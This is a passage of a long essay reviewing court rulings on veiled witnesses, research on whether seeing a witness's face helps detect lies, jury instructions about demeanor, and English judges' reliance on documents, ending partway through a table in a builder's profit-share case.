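Some Muslim women have asked to give evidence in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes, and courts have had to decide how much seeing a witness's face matters. Making a witness take off her veil restricts her religious freedom, so a court needs a good reason to do it. The usual reason given is that nobody can properly judge her honesty without seeing her face.

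### The veil rulings

In *Re S*, an English family case from 2006 that Leggatt describes, a young woman asked the court to annul a marriage she said she had been forced into. She agreed to take off her veil if the only man present, her own barrister, could not see her face, so he hid behind an umbrella. The judge, Mrs Justice Macur, did not set out a balancing test, but she recommended that courts use a female judge and a screen in similar cases. She also wrote that observing a witness's demeanor was "essential to assess accuracy and credibility", so she treated the face as a guide to honest mistakes as well as lies.

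A formal test came from Canada. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S* (2012), a woman known as N.S. had accused her cousin and her uncle of sexually assaulting her when she was a child. She wanted to wear her niqab while testifying at a preliminary hearing. The judge there ordered her to remove it. He thought her belief was "not that strong", since she had unveiled for a driver's licence photograph, although a woman had taken it. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for four of the seven Supreme Court judges, held that a belief has to be sincere, not strong, to qualify for protection. She told trial judges to ask four questions:

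1. Would removing the veil interfere with the witness's religious freedom?
2. Would wearing it create a serious risk to the fairness of the trial?
3. Can the court find an arrangement that respects both rights?
4. If not, would removing the veil do more good than harm?

If nobody disputes what the witness says, she can keep her veil on. If the defendant could go to prison and the case turns on whether she is honest, the danger of convicting an innocent person is a strong reason to remove it, but the judge must also consider the harm to the witness and the risk that other veiled women will stop reporting crimes. McLachlin doubted that any compromise would work for N.S. Sending men out of the courtroom would affect the defendants' right to attend their own trial, and N.S.'s beliefs might not allow her to unveil behind a screen or on closed-circuit television. The court sent the case back to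 the first judge to apply the test.

McLachlin had no expert testimony, and the only research in the record was an unpublished four-page review, which suggested that untrained people cannot accurately detect lies from a speaker's face. She still found a "strong connection" between seeing a witness's face and a fair trial, because the common law had long assumed one and nobody had shown the assumption to be wrong. She accepted that later research might strengthen or weaken the argument.

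Two of her colleagues wanted a complete ban on niqabs for witnesses. Justice LeBel argued that a trial is an act of communication among the people in the courtroom and with the public, and that a veil restricts it. Experiments on lie detection cannot refute that argument because it does not depend on faces revealing anything about honesty.

Justice Abella dissented. She conceded that seeing more of a face is better than seeing less, but pointed out that courts often manage with less. They hear some witnesses through interpreters and others by telephone, and a stroke can alter a witness's expressions. In an earlier case the court had admitted a three-year-old's statement to her mother, although the child never testified. A veiled witness still answers questions, and people can hear her voice and see her eyes and gestures. Abella would have ordered a witness to unveil only if her face was directly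 relevant, for example if her identity was in dispute.

The following year a defendant charged with witness intimidation wore a niqab at Blackfriars Crown Court in London. A policewoman who knew her easily confirmed her identity by looking at her face in private. In *The Queen v. D (R)*, Murphy (2013) assumed that her belief was sincere, partly because questioning her about it might "smack of a religious inquisition". He then applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows limits on religious practice if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, are necessary in a democratic society, and are proportionate, meaning that they go no further than the aim requires.

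Murphy thought it was of "cardinal importance" in almost all cases for jurors to see a witness. Otherwise, he wrote, the witness would be "effectively immunised against cross-examination". The prosecution had asked him only to warn the defendant about the possible consequences of hiding her face and to give the jury a suitable direction.

ICLR's *Woman wearing niqab* (2013) summarizes Murphy's order. The defendant could wear her veil for most of the trial but had to remove it to give evidence. She could then use a video link, or a screen that hid her from the public but not from the judge, jury and lawyers. The order is a reasonable compromise, but it fits badly with one of his reasons, that jurors rightly watch a defendant throughout a trial, including while other people testify. If her face were that informative, letting her cover it for most of the trial would deprive jurors of a great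 deal of evidence.

Robson (2016), in *The Veiled Lodger*, recalls that some people praised the ruling as common sense and others condemned it as an unjustified interference with the defendant's rights. The ruling did not bind other courts, but Fry, in *Justice is not blind*, worried that it would still suggest that the niqab was incompatible with justice. Murphy hoped that Parliament or a higher court would soon settle the question.

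### Leggatt's objection

The belief behind these rulings is much older than they are. At a murder trial in 1615, Sir Edward Coke reportedly told a defendant to uncover her face because "the countenance is often an index to the mind". Leggatt, who takes the story from an 1821 book, argues that whether seeing a face helps is an empirical question, which precedent cannot settle. He asks how judges can restrict religious freedom on this ground without evidence that watching a witness helps.

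Leggatt and McLachlin disagree mainly about the burden of proof. She would keep the traditional assumption until someone produced compelling evidence against it, while he would not let a court act on it without evidence in its favor. Leggatt has the stronger position when only the witness's rights are at risk. The choice is harder when a defendant may go to prison, because both the witness and the defendant then have rights at risk, and in 2012 the court had almost no research to consider. The answer should therefore depend on what the research shows.

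Leggatt also argues that the reasoning in the veil cases would disqualify blind people from sitting as trial judges or jurors. No such ban exists, and he thinks it would be wrong to create one. Few people would say that a trial before a blind judge was unfair, even though that judge may sit alone. A defender of the rulings might reply that a blind juror, unlike a judge sitting alone, sits with others who can describe what they saw.

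A 2021 Polish study by Sak-Wernicka compared how well blind and sighted people judge honesty. According to Leggatt, the blind participants were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study can easily miss a small difference, so this does not prove that the two groups are equally good, but it gives no sign that blind people are at a disadvantage.

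After the Canadian ruling, Leach and colleagues (2016) tested how niqabs affect lie detection in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Leggatt reports that people distinguished lies from truths slightly more accurately when speakers wore niqabs than when they were bare-headed. Denault and colleagues published a critique of the study in 2017. Leggatt acknowledges criticism of its methods and says the reason for the higher accuracy is debatable, so he relies only on the more modest conclusion that a niqab does not make lies harder to detect.

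McLachlin also thought that a cross-examining lawyer could notice uncertainty in a witness's face and use it to decide what to ask next. Even a perfect study of observers couldn't test this. Researchers would have to compare what lawyers draw out of veiled and unveiled witnesses.

### Sight, sound or both

The 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo is the largest body of evidence on what seeing a face adds, but later writers report its results differently. In *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, Vrij and Fisher give accuracy as 63% when observers only hear the speaker, 52% when they only see the speaker and 56% when they do both. If these figures were right, letting listeners also see the speaker would lower their accuracy by seven percentage points. Leggatt instead reports that accuracy is about the same whether or not listeners can see the speaker, but falls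 from 54% to 50% when observers see but don't hear the speaker.

Leggatt is right. The figures of 63%, 52% and 56% do appear in the meta-analysis, but they are the percentages of statements that observers judged to be true, after a statistical adjustment for other differences between the studies. They measure how trusting the observers were. The accuracy figures are much closer together:

| What observers had | Judgments that were correct | Statements judged true | Statements judged true, adjusted |
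|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% | 56.2% |

In the meta-analysis, a silent picture is almost useless, and adding a picture to the sound makes very little difference. The gap between 53.0% and 54.0% would mean one more correct judgment in every hundred, and after adjustment it shrinks to about a fifth of a percentage point. The meta-analysis therefore does not show that faces mislead people who can also hear the speaker.

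These figures mostly compare different experiments, which may have used different speakers and different lies. Bond and DePaulo therefore also looked at 50 studies that each tested more than one medium. Observers did clearly worse with silent video than with sound alone, sound and picture together, or even a written transcript. Adding the picture to the sound improved accuracy by only 0.06 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the top of the margin of error, the picture would improve accuracy by one or two percentage points. A niqab hides only part of the picture, so it should reduce accuracy by less than that.

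The veil also leaves the eyes uncovered. Most people wrongly think that looking away is a sign of lying, and jurors can make this mistake with a veiled witness as easily as with any other.

A witness's appearance can still affect whether people believe her. Leggatt cites research in which observers were more likely to disbelieve untidy people and to consider attractive people honest. Other studies found that black clothing makes a worse impression than light clothing, which could count against a woman in a black veil. Judges should take that risk of prejudice seriously, but it does not justify making her unveil on the ground that jurors need to see whether she is lying.

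### Live testimony and transcripts

By 1991 several experiments had compared people who watched a speaker with people who read the same words, and Wellborn reviewed them.

In a 1968 study by Norman Maier and James Thurber, students acted out interviews in which a professor asked whether a student had altered an exam before returning it for a new grade. About 50 people watched the interviews, about 50 heard recordings and about 50 read transcripts. Listeners and readers correctly judged whether the student was lying about 77% of the time, and watchers only 58%. However, because the students were playing parts, they may have acted the way they thought liars behave, which would make this poor evidence about real lies.

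In 1979, Hocking and colleagues told criminal justice students that lying well was important in police work and that their school would learn how they had done. The students then answered questions on camera, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, and 719 observers judged them. On factual questions, observers who watched color video with sound were right 63.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who read a transcript, a difference that chance could explain. Observers who saw the video without sound were right only 46.7% of the time.

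Gerald Miller and Norman Fontes also included live interviews. Their observers did no better than chance whether they sat in the room, watched a video or read a transcript. Those who heard only the audio did worse. This last result does not match the other experiments, and the later meta-analysis found no such disadvantage.

The oldest experiment is also the one most like a trial. In 1924 William Marston had two juries hear 12 witnesses in person and gave two other juries the transcript. The juries that read the testimony reached more accurate and more complete findings. Both juries that heard the witnesses in person believed a dishonest one who described absurd events with "extreme self-confidence". Four juries are far too few to establish a general rule, but it is easy to see how the witness's confidence could mislead a jury in the room, while readers had only the absurd story to judge.

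Wellborn concluded that watching a witness does not help and may do harm. The claim of harm now looks too strong. When Bond and DePaulo combined the experiments available by 2005, accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone, and sound with a picture. This contradicts the traditional view that watching helps, but it doesn't show a reliable advantage for reading either. In five comparisons, readers judged fewer statements to be true than people who saw and heard the speaker. A tribunal that decides cases on paper might therefore disbelieve more people without getting better at telling liars from honest people.

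One experiment seems to favor showing more of the witness's body, but it is not enough reason to redesign the witness box. In the 1979 study, by Glenn Littlepage and Martin Pineault, everyone heard the speakers, but people who saw only the face caught 35% of the lies, compared with 85% for those who saw only the body. Wellborn notes that a witness box usually shows the face and hides much of the body, which would be the worse view if that result holds generally. But Hocking and colleagues found that pictures of the body did not help with factual answers, and Bond and DePaulo found no general advantage for the body.

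Experiments also cast doubt on Macur's claim that demeanor helps a judge assess a witness's accuracy. In a study that Wellborn describes, Gary Wells and colleagues staged a theft 127 times, each time in front of one witness, who then tried to pick out the thief from photographs. Mock jurors watched the cross-examination of 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had not. They were as likely to believe the mistaken witnesses as the accurate ones, and they mostly believed those who seemed confident. Lawyers objected that students had asked the questions from a script, but when researchers repeated the experiment in 1989 in a real courtroom with volunteer lawyers, they got the same basic result. The jurors in both studies made these mistakes despite having a full view of the witnesses' faces, though neither study tested whether reading a transcript would have been better.

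### How a witness changes under questioning

Experiments with short recordings may miss sudden changes in a witness, which experienced judges value most. In the Canadian veil case, McLachlin quoted a New Zealand judge who had faced a similar question about burkas. He described a witness who speaks calmly and then starts to gabble, and a look that conveys "I hoped not to be asked that question". The Supreme Court of Canada majority called such changes "highly instructive".

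This has some support from Bond and DePaulo, who found that people were slightly more accurate when they had seen the speaker before and so had something to compare with. But a change in manner shows only that the question has upset the witness. A truthful woman may look at the floor because a lawyer has just accused her of inventing a rape.

Wellborn cites experiments showing that suspicious questioning puts honest people under stress, which observers mistake for deceit. Psychologists call this the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who accuses his wife of infidelity and takes her distress as proof. Cross-examination is suspicious questioning by design, so it is likely to produce the same mistake.

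A lawyer who sees a witness's expression change can ask another question, and the answer may expose a contradiction. If the lawyer only invites the jury to remember the look on the witness's face, jurors learn very little. Seeing a witness unveiled may therefore help the questioner even if it does not help the people deciding the case, though nobody in the veil cases offered evidence of how much it helps the questioner.

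### Screens, masks and video links

Courts allow some witnesses to testify out of sight of some people in the courtroom. In Canada, children can testify from behind a screen or by closed-circuit television so that they do not have to see the defendant. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld these arrangements in 2010 because the defendant can still see the child. Before allowing testimony by sound alone, a Canadian judge had to consider whether not seeing the witness would harm either side.

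English law is similar. As Murphy explains, a screen can hide a witness from the defendant and the public, while the judge, jury and lawyers can still see the witness. Other witnesses appear by live link, or the court plays a recorded interview. But in *van Mechelen v. The Netherlands* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair where anonymous police officers had testified and the defendant could not observe their demeanor under questioning.

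These rules protect the view of whoever decides the case more than anyone else's. If the purpose is to catch liars, that priority is hard to defend, because seeing the witness's face gives the decision-maker almost no help in detecting lies. It makes more sense for other purposes. The parties need to know who is speaking, and a defendant's right to confront an accuser does not depend on anyone's skill at reading faces.

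For the same reason, a video link is unlikely to make lies harder to detect. Wellborn reports that in Miller and Fontes's experiment, observers were equally accurate whether they watched video or read transcripts, and almost exactly as accurate when they were in the room.

A video link might still affect whether people believe the witness. In Bond and DePaulo's collection of studies, people who talked with a speaker were more trusting than those who only watched, but no more accurate. If the same happens in court, a judge may believe a witness in the room slightly more often than one on a screen. This is only a possibility, because the experiments did not involve judges or modern video hearings. But in a close case between two people, it would be safer to hear both in the room or both by video.

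A medical mask hides about as much of the face as a niqab does, and the same evidence applies to it. Muffled speech is a bigger worry, because observers who can't hear a witness do no better than chance, whereas losing the picture reduces accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. A court that has to choose between a clear view of a witness and a clear recording of the answers should choose the recording.

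## What juries are told about demeanor and what they do with it

A judge who decides a case alone has to give reasons, which sometimes show that demeanor played a part, but jurors give only a verdict. The American trial judge Mark Bennett notes in *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* (2017) that jurors' conclusions about whom to believe are nearly impossible to overturn. The judge's instructions are therefore a court's best chance to influence how jurors use demeanor.

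### Standard instructions

Most judges start from pattern instructions, standard wordings that they adapt to each trial. Federal courts in the western United States use the Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses*, which lets jurors consider "the witness's manner while testifying". Manner is third on its list of factors, after the witness's opportunity to observe events and the witness's memory, and before bias and contradictory evidence. *1.7 Credibility of Witnesses*, for the start of the trial, has the same list. The current wording omits the witness's appearance, which an older version included and Ekman criticized in 1992 as probably the most misleading factor.

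A Georgia statute, *§ 24-14-4. Determining where preponderance of evidence lies* (2018), has a similar list. It lets jurors weigh witnesses' "manner of testifying" along with their intelligence, their interest in the case and the probability of what they say. In *Judging Demeanor*, the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025) quote the 2024 edition of a separate Georgia instruction, which lets jurors infer criminal intent from "words, conduct, demeanor, motive, and other circumstances". They read this as inviting jurors to judge how the defendant looks in court. "Demeanor" may instead refer to how the defendant behaved at the time of the alleged crime, since the words, conduct and motive presumably date from then, but a juror could easily read it as they do.

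The Crown Court Compendium, a guide for judges in England and Wales, addresses demeanor indirectly. According to *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022), the 2020 edition suggested warning jurors not to take so many notes that they fail to observe a witness's manner. It also suggested reminding jurors, when they hear a statement from someone who is not in court, that they have had no chance to assess that person's demeanor. The latest version is the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026), updated in March.

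Scottish guidance was more explicit. The 2021 edition of the Judicial Institute's *Jury Manual* advised judges to tell jurors that they could look at witnesses' "body language" as well as the content of their evidence, and compare that evidence with the rest of the case. The latest version, from October 2026, includes a chapter on false assumptions about rape and domestic abuse.

None of these wordings explains how an honest manner differs from a dishonest one. Jurors have to rely on what they already believe, and most people believe that liars look away.

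### Defendants who do not testify

Jurors can consider whether a witness's manner fits the testimony. A defendant who does not testify says nothing that could be a lie, so jurors who use that defendant's demeanor must be inferring something else, such as guilt from a nervous look. Experiments on lie detection do not test whether people can do that.

In *Commonwealth v. Ruiz*, Massachusetts tried Carlos Ruiz and Yaritza Delacruz together for heroin trafficking, based on evidence from the apartment they shared. Neither testified. During deliberations the jurors asked whether they could consider the defendants' body language as evidence. The judge replied that it was "not evidence" but that they were entitled to consider what they had observed of the defendants' demeanor. An hour later they convicted Ruiz and acquitted Delacruz. A state appeals court upheld the conviction in 2021.

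Jurors in Washington State asked almost the same question in *State v. Barry*, about another defendant who had not testified. Over the defense's objection, the judge answered that "evidence includes what you witness in the courtroom". The jury convicted Barry, and in 2015 the state's supreme court found no constitutional error.

Both judges allowed jurors to consider demeanor, but they disagreed about whether it is evidence. The Massachusetts answer, that it is not, is harder to apply because jurors are supposed to decide a case on the evidence.

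Prosecutors also draw attention to the demeanor of silent defendants, and can use calm, laughter or tears to suggest guilt. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr collect examples. In one federal trial, the prosecutor asked jurors whether they would be "as calm as he has been" in the defendant's seat. In another, the prosecutor pointed out that the defendant had laughed during damaging testimony. In a third, the prosecutor noted that the defendant had cried when a witness identified his voice on a recording.

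Appeals courts called all three comments improper, but only the remark about laughter led to a reversal. The supreme courts of Georgia and Ohio have allowed such comments. Some courts object that a prosecutor who mentions a silent defendant's manner indirectly penalizes the defendant for using the constitutional right not to testify. That objection doesn't help defendants who do testify, or those whose manner jurors notice without prompting.

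### What 64 mock juries discussed

In Scotland, as in many countries, researchers may not ask real jurors what they said in the jury room. Chalmers and colleagues therefore recruited 863 people eligible for jury service and divided them into 64 juries. Each jury watched a film, about an hour long, of actors performing a trial in the High Court in Edinburgh. Half saw a rape trial and the other half an assault trial. The researchers then recorded the juries deliberating for up to 90 minutes. The main aim was to study Scotland's unusual "not proven" verdict, but the recordings also showed how jurors decided whom to believe.

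| What jurors mentioned | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) | All juries (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature of content | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 | 56 |
| Fit with other evidence | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Self-contradiction | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Any feature of delivery | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Emotion | 3 | 24 | 27 |
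| Nervousness | 15 | 12 | 27 |

Every jury discussed what the witnesses said, and three-quarters also discussed body language. Jurors doubted witnesses who looked away, wrung their hands or licked their lips. One juror who claimed to be familiar with body language distrusted the man accused of rape because he often looked to the left. The judge in the film had told jurors to allow for nerves, and a few reminded the others, but many still treated fidgeting as a sign of lying.

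Jurors discussed emotion almost entirely in the rape trial. The actor playing the complainer, the Scottish term for an alleged victim, was visibly upset. Some jurors believed her for that reason, others thought she was not upset enough, and others suspected her of faking her distress. In the assault trial, jurors hardly mentioned the emotions of the man who had been stabbed, although he testified fairly unemotionally.

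Jurors did not always reason better when they focused on the content of testimony. The complainer in the rape trial gave a detailed account that matched her injuries, which should have counted in her favor. Some jurors decided that she had made up the story to fit the bruises, or that a traumatized woman would remember less. In 27 of the 32 rape juries, someone suggested that she wanted revenge because the man would not resume their relationship. There was no evidence in the trial that she wanted to resume it, and the two had spoken only twice by telephone since it ended. Telling jurors to ignore demeanor would not correct mistakes like these.

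The figures count a cue if even one juror mentioned it, so they do not show that body language decided 48 verdicts. The judge's instructions also allowed jurors to consider body language. Because the trials were fictional, nobody can check whether the jurors believed the right person.

Cusine, in *Mock trials no substitute for the real thing*, argues that mock trials are no basis for telling jurors to ignore body language. He adds that people use it sensibly all the time, such as when they leave a pub because someone looks angry. But unlike a lying witness, the angry person is not trying to deceive anyone. Ross suggested that the mock jurors relied on body language more than real jurors would, because they knew nerves could not explain an actor's behavior. The researchers replied in *The truth about jurors and body language*, published by Scottish Legal News, that nervousness had come up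 in 27 of the juries.

Other research is mixed on how much demeanor matters to jurors. Chalmers and colleagues describe an earlier study by Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro, in which mock jurors watched live performances of a rape trial. The complainant gave the same account either calmly or in visible distress. Jurors described the calm complainant as "cold" or "calculating", and most found her more credible when she was distressed. Because her words stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that manner can change whom jurors believe than the Scottish counts are. But when researchers in New Zealand interviewed 575 jurors from 48 real criminal trials, most seemed to have assessed witnesses carefully and by the content of their evidence. Those jurors were describing their reasoning afterward, though, and may have left out reasons they found embarrassing.

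### Character, race and culture

Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr argue that the main problem with a defendant's demeanor is that it lets jurors use character evidence that the law normally forbids, not that jurors are poor at detecting lies. American prosecutors may not argue that a defendant probably committed a crime because he is the sort of person who commits crimes. If a man on trial for burglary has an old burglary conviction, for example, courts restrict what jurors may hear about it, because jurors might convict him for his past.

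Suppose a man on trial for burglary has no record, but slouches and glares in court. A juror takes this as a sign of bad character, and then takes the bad character as a sign that he committed the burglary. The law forbids the second step. The first is even less reliable than inferring bad character from an old conviction, which at least records something the defendant did. Jurors see the slouch without a lawyer offering it as evidence, so no judge decides whether they should consider it.

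The two professors count physical appearance as part of demeanor, so their argument covers skin color and build as well as behavior. They say that jurors interpret strangers through their own upbringing, and that the manners of white men are an advantage in court. The legal scholar Joseph Rand called the resulting disadvantage for Black witnesses a "demeanor gap". A much-discussed example is the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a young Black woman who was a prosecution witness at George Zimmerman's trial for killing Trayvon Martin. She was uncomfortable on the stand, and the defense portrayed her as rude and disrespectful.

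The same behavior can mislead jurors about some groups more than others. Chalmers and colleagues cite research finding that some people from minority groups are especially nervous as witnesses because they expect others to judge them by a stereotype. Some avoid eye contact as a mark of respect. Autistic adults are more likely to seem deceptive when telling the truth, partly because they may fidget or make less eye contact. Trauma can make a victim suppress emotion and seem cold.

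The evidence that race affects jurors' readings of demeanor in particular verdicts is less direct. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr cite an experiment in which people judged young Black men to be taller, heavier and more capable of harm than white men of the same size, but it measured impressions of strength rather than honesty or guilt. They also think something about Ruiz probably made him look to the jurors like a drug dealer, and point to the stereotype of Latino men as traffickers. That is possible, but nobody outside the jury room can tell. The jurors may have had another reason to connect him with the heroin, or may have used Delacruz's body language to acquit her.

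### Warning jurors about demeanor

One possible reform is to tell jurors that demeanor can mislead them. Ekman (1992), in *Proposed Instructions to Juries about Judging Credibility*, drafted a warning against being swayed by clothes, attractiveness or nervous habits. But he wanted jurors to keep watching faces, gestures and posture, and to look for mismatches between a witness's manner and words. Later research gives little reason to think ordinary jurors can identify liars from such mismatches.

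Bennett's instruction goes further. It explains that scientific research has found no necessary connection between lying and "common cultural cues" such as shifty eyes, grimaces and stammering. It also covers reliability, explaining that confident witnesses are not necessarily more accurate than hesitant ones and that sincere witnesses can have false memories. It then lists better things to consider, including motives, earlier statements and conflicts with other evidence. Bennett gives each juror a written copy before the lawyers' opening statements. By 2017 he had used the instruction in all his jury trials for about three years, and no lawyer had objected.

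The lack of objections shows that lawyers on both sides can accept the instruction, but not that the instruction changes what jurors do. Its wording is also cautious, and a juror told that shifty eyes are "not necessarily" a sign of lying may conclude that they sometimes are. Bennett expects the instruction to help lawyers attack witnesses more effectively, so the part about false memories could make jurors doubt accurate witnesses as well as mistaken ones.

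A judge can also warn jurors about the wrong mistake. In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Lyonel Manurewa Te Pou Taniwha v R* (2016), a man appealed against convictions that included rape. The complainant had become visibly distressed when she saw a photograph of a towel that she said he had forced into her mouth. The prosecutor told the jury that the distress was not fake and that her demeanor was "very compelling". At the start of the trial, the judge had warned jurors that watching a witness's demeanor was "not necessarily a good way to assess their evidence". But his examples were of hesitant or unconfident witnesses who may still be truthful. He gave none of a convincing witness who is lying or mistaken, which was the defense's worry. In his summing-up, he also asked jurors how the witnesses had "performed under cross-examination".

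The man argued that the judge should have given a warning tailored to the complainant's demeanor. The court accepted that research generally finds demeanor of little or no help, but dismissed his appeal. The jury had other evidence to consider, including the pair's text messages from the next day, which mentioned the towel.

### Presuming that a defendant's demeanor is prejudicial

Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr want a new rule of evidence, which they call Rule 404(c). At present, a defendant usually has to show that a reference to demeanor caused unfair harm. Under their rule, demeanor would not count as evidence unless the prosecution could show a specific, legitimate use for it, such as checking whether the defendant matches a witness's description. The judge would then weigh that use against the risk of prejudice, and an appeals court would review the decision afresh. A judge would normally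 answer no to the question Ruiz's jury asked.

The rule would be stricter for a silent defendant than for one who testifies. If the defendant testified, prosecutors could still try to show that something in his manner indicated he was lying at that moment. The professors doubt that prosecutors could ever show this, though they allow for an unusual case in which jurors have watched someone long enough to notice a marked change in manner.

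Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr compare demeanor with other things that the US Supreme Court already treats as risky. For example, a state may not make defendants wear prison clothes in front of the jury, and it needs a strong reason to give them antipsychotic drugs during the trial. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a court can let a defendant change into a suit but can't stop jurors from seeing his face and posture. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr accept that no instruction will prevent snap judgments. They reject putting defendants behind a screen, partly because being seen can give defendants dignity and make jurors take more care.

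They acknowledge that this creates a difficulty for their proposal. They welcome the sympathy jurors may feel for a defendant they can see, but that sympathy may depend on the same unreliable impressions as suspicion. One could defend the imbalance by pointing out that criminal law already treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The proposal mainly protects defendants, so it would do little for people like the complainer in the Scottish film, whom jurors disbelieved for being too calm or too upset.

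Even without a new rule, judges could stop telling jurors to consider demeanor, and prosecutors could stop commenting on silent defendants. Chalmers and colleagues want Scottish judges to stop directing jurors' attention to body language. This would do little harm to jurors' accuracy, since seeing a speaker adds almost nothing when people can already hear the words. The researchers recommend that judges explain why cues such as eye contact are misleading, preferably at the start of the trial, before jurors have settled on a version of events. They do not recommend simply ordering jurors to ignore body language, because that might make jurors think about it more.

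### Whether instructions change verdicts or accuracy

Nobody appears to have tested whether Bennett's instruction or the proposed Rule 404(c) changes verdicts. The studies that Chalmers and colleagues review also don't show that a warning about demeanor helps jurors tell lying witnesses from honest ones.

Those studies do suggest that guidance can change how jurors talk and think. Ellison and Munro gave some mock jurors information about how rape victims react, from either the judge or an expert witness. These jurors mentioned the complainant's emotions less often and were more likely to suggest reasons why she might seem calm. They were less likely to say that greater distress would have affected their verdict. In another experiment, mock jurors who received guidance on the real signs of truthfulness understood those signs better.

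In a 2022 experiment by Faye Nitschke and colleagues, an instruction on how trauma affects testimony backfired. People who read it rated complainants as less credible, whether or not the complainants showed emotion. The researchers suspected that the instruction had left people unsure how to judge credibility and therefore more sceptical of everyone. The experiment took place online with written materials, so the effect may be different in a courtroom.

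In a useful test, researchers would show several juries the same witnesses, some of them known to be lying, then give the juries different instructions and let them deliberate. They would need to score the results by d′, which separates skill at telling liars from honest witnesses from a general tendency to disbelieve. They should also compare results for witnesses of different races and backgrounds, because an instruction might leave average accuracy unchanged but still stop jurors from disbelieving honest witnesses in one group more often than in another.

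## English judges' turn to documents and inherent probability

In most English civil and family cases, a judge decides the facts without a jury. Since the 1980s, many of these judges have come to rely less on a witness's demeanor and more on contemporaneous documents and inherent probability. Inherent probability is how likely an account is, given what the judge knows about the people and circumstances.

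### From courtroom doubts to psychology

In 1985 the High Court judge Thomas Bingham published "The Judge as Juror", an essay that listed five tests of a witness's evidence. The first is whether it fits the facts that the parties accept or that other evidence clearly shows. The next three are whether it is consistent with itself, whether it matches what the witness has said at other times, and whether the witness is honest about matters outside the case. The fifth is demeanor, and the barrister Hill (2021), in *The Importance of Contemporary Documents*, quotes a later judge's remark that Bingham put it "last, and least of all".

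Bingham asked what a judge should make of a foreign witness who becomes angry when accused of lying. The anger could be a liar's bluster or an honest person's reaction to an insult. *Miss Demeanour and her concertina* reproduces his conclusion that judges who rely on demeanor usually attach importance to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm".

Leggatt found more than 50 judgments that refer to the essay, but pointed out that Bingham and the judges he quoted relied on their own experience in court. None of them cited a scientific study.

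Leggatt first drew on the science in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), which he decided as a trial judge in the Commercial Court. There he discussed the reliability of memory rather than lying. He argued that people rewrite their memories whenever they retrieve them, and that neither a vivid memory nor a confident witness is more likely to be right. People also revise their memories of past beliefs to match their current ones.

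A lawsuit makes a witness's memory less reliable. The witness usually wants one side to win. A lawyer drafts the witness's statement, often years after the events, and the witness rereads it before the trial. By then the witness may be remembering the statement more than the events. Leggatt concluded that in a commercial case a judge should place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses recall of conversations, and should work from the documents and "known or probable facts". He still thought cross-examination useful for probing the documents and learning about a witness's personality, motives and working habits.

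The second step was Leggatt's judgment in *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), an immigration appeal. A tribunal had rejected a man's account of torture. His lawyer argued that the man had made a good impression, but that it had faded during the three months the tribunal took to produce its decision. Leggatt replied that such an impression should have carried little weight anyway, and could not have made up for the many inconsistencies in the man's story. He accepted that judges probably cannot ignore demeanor altogether, but he called testing the content of testimony against other evidence "the only objective and reliable approach".

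Many lawyers still saw value in demeanor. Before his 2022 lecture at a family finance conference, Leggatt asked the audience of about 200 whether a witness's demeanor may offer important information about honesty, and 85% said yes. He also described two family judgments given a few days apart that July, each involving a father who might have injured his baby. One judge warned herself against drawing conclusions from demeanor, while the other seems to have given substantial weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable".

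### The method step by step

These judges did not lay down a fixed procedure, but their advice amounts to five steps:

1. Establish the facts that both sides accept or that trustworthy records show.
2. Compare each side's account with those facts.
3. Check whether each account is consistent with itself and with what the witness said earlier.
4. Consider each witness's motives and how probable each account is.
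5. Decide whom to believe.

Hill describes a 2020 case in which Mr Justice Warby held that it was an error of principle to ask whether to believe a witness before considering the documents. A patient of Dr Dutta, a cosmetic surgeon, said he had offered her a discount to have an operation. A disciplinary tribunal found the patient "emphatic and assured" about events ten years earlier, and then asked whether the documents ruled her account out. When Dutta's lawyer showed her authentic records that contradicted her, she insisted they must be fakes. Warby thought she was protecting her belief in her own story, which an honest witness can do as easily as a liar.

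The order in which a tribunal considers the evidence matters because someone who has already decided to believe a witness can explain away almost any document. If the judge starts with the document, the witness has to explain any conflict with it.

### A builder's claim to a share of the profits

*EJW Builders v Marshall* is a good test of the method because many of the documents seemed to favor the side that lost. Audrey and Edward Marshall owned a hotel in Trowbridge, in the west of England, and wanted to turn it into four houses. Eamonn Wynne, a builder, claimed that by 8 February 2019 the Marshalls had orally agreed to pay his building costs and a salary of £1,500 a week, and to give him a third of the profits. The Marshalls said they had hired him only to do the work.

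In *EJW Builders Ltd & Anor v Marshall & Ors*, the trial judge, Matthews (2025), told the parties that judges have no "supernatural powers" for sensing when someone is mistaken or lying. He thought all five witnesses were trying to tell the truth, so the dispute was about the reliability of their evidence.

Some facts were fairly certain. A businessman who had planned to buy the hotel had lost interest by the start of February 2019. A standard building contract dated 17 June 2019 set a price of £825,000 and did not mention a salary or a share of profits. Wynne kept changing his evidence about whether he had signed the contract, but he recognized his signature and eventually accepted that he possibly had.

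Several other documents did mention sharing profits, and Matthews had to decide what each one proved.

| Document | What it said | How Matthews read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wynne's message to a finance broker, February 2019 | He would get the build cost and a share of the profits | Wynne's own view |
| Emails to Wynne's solicitors, June 2019 | The profits would be split three ways, "as agreed" | Wynne's own view |
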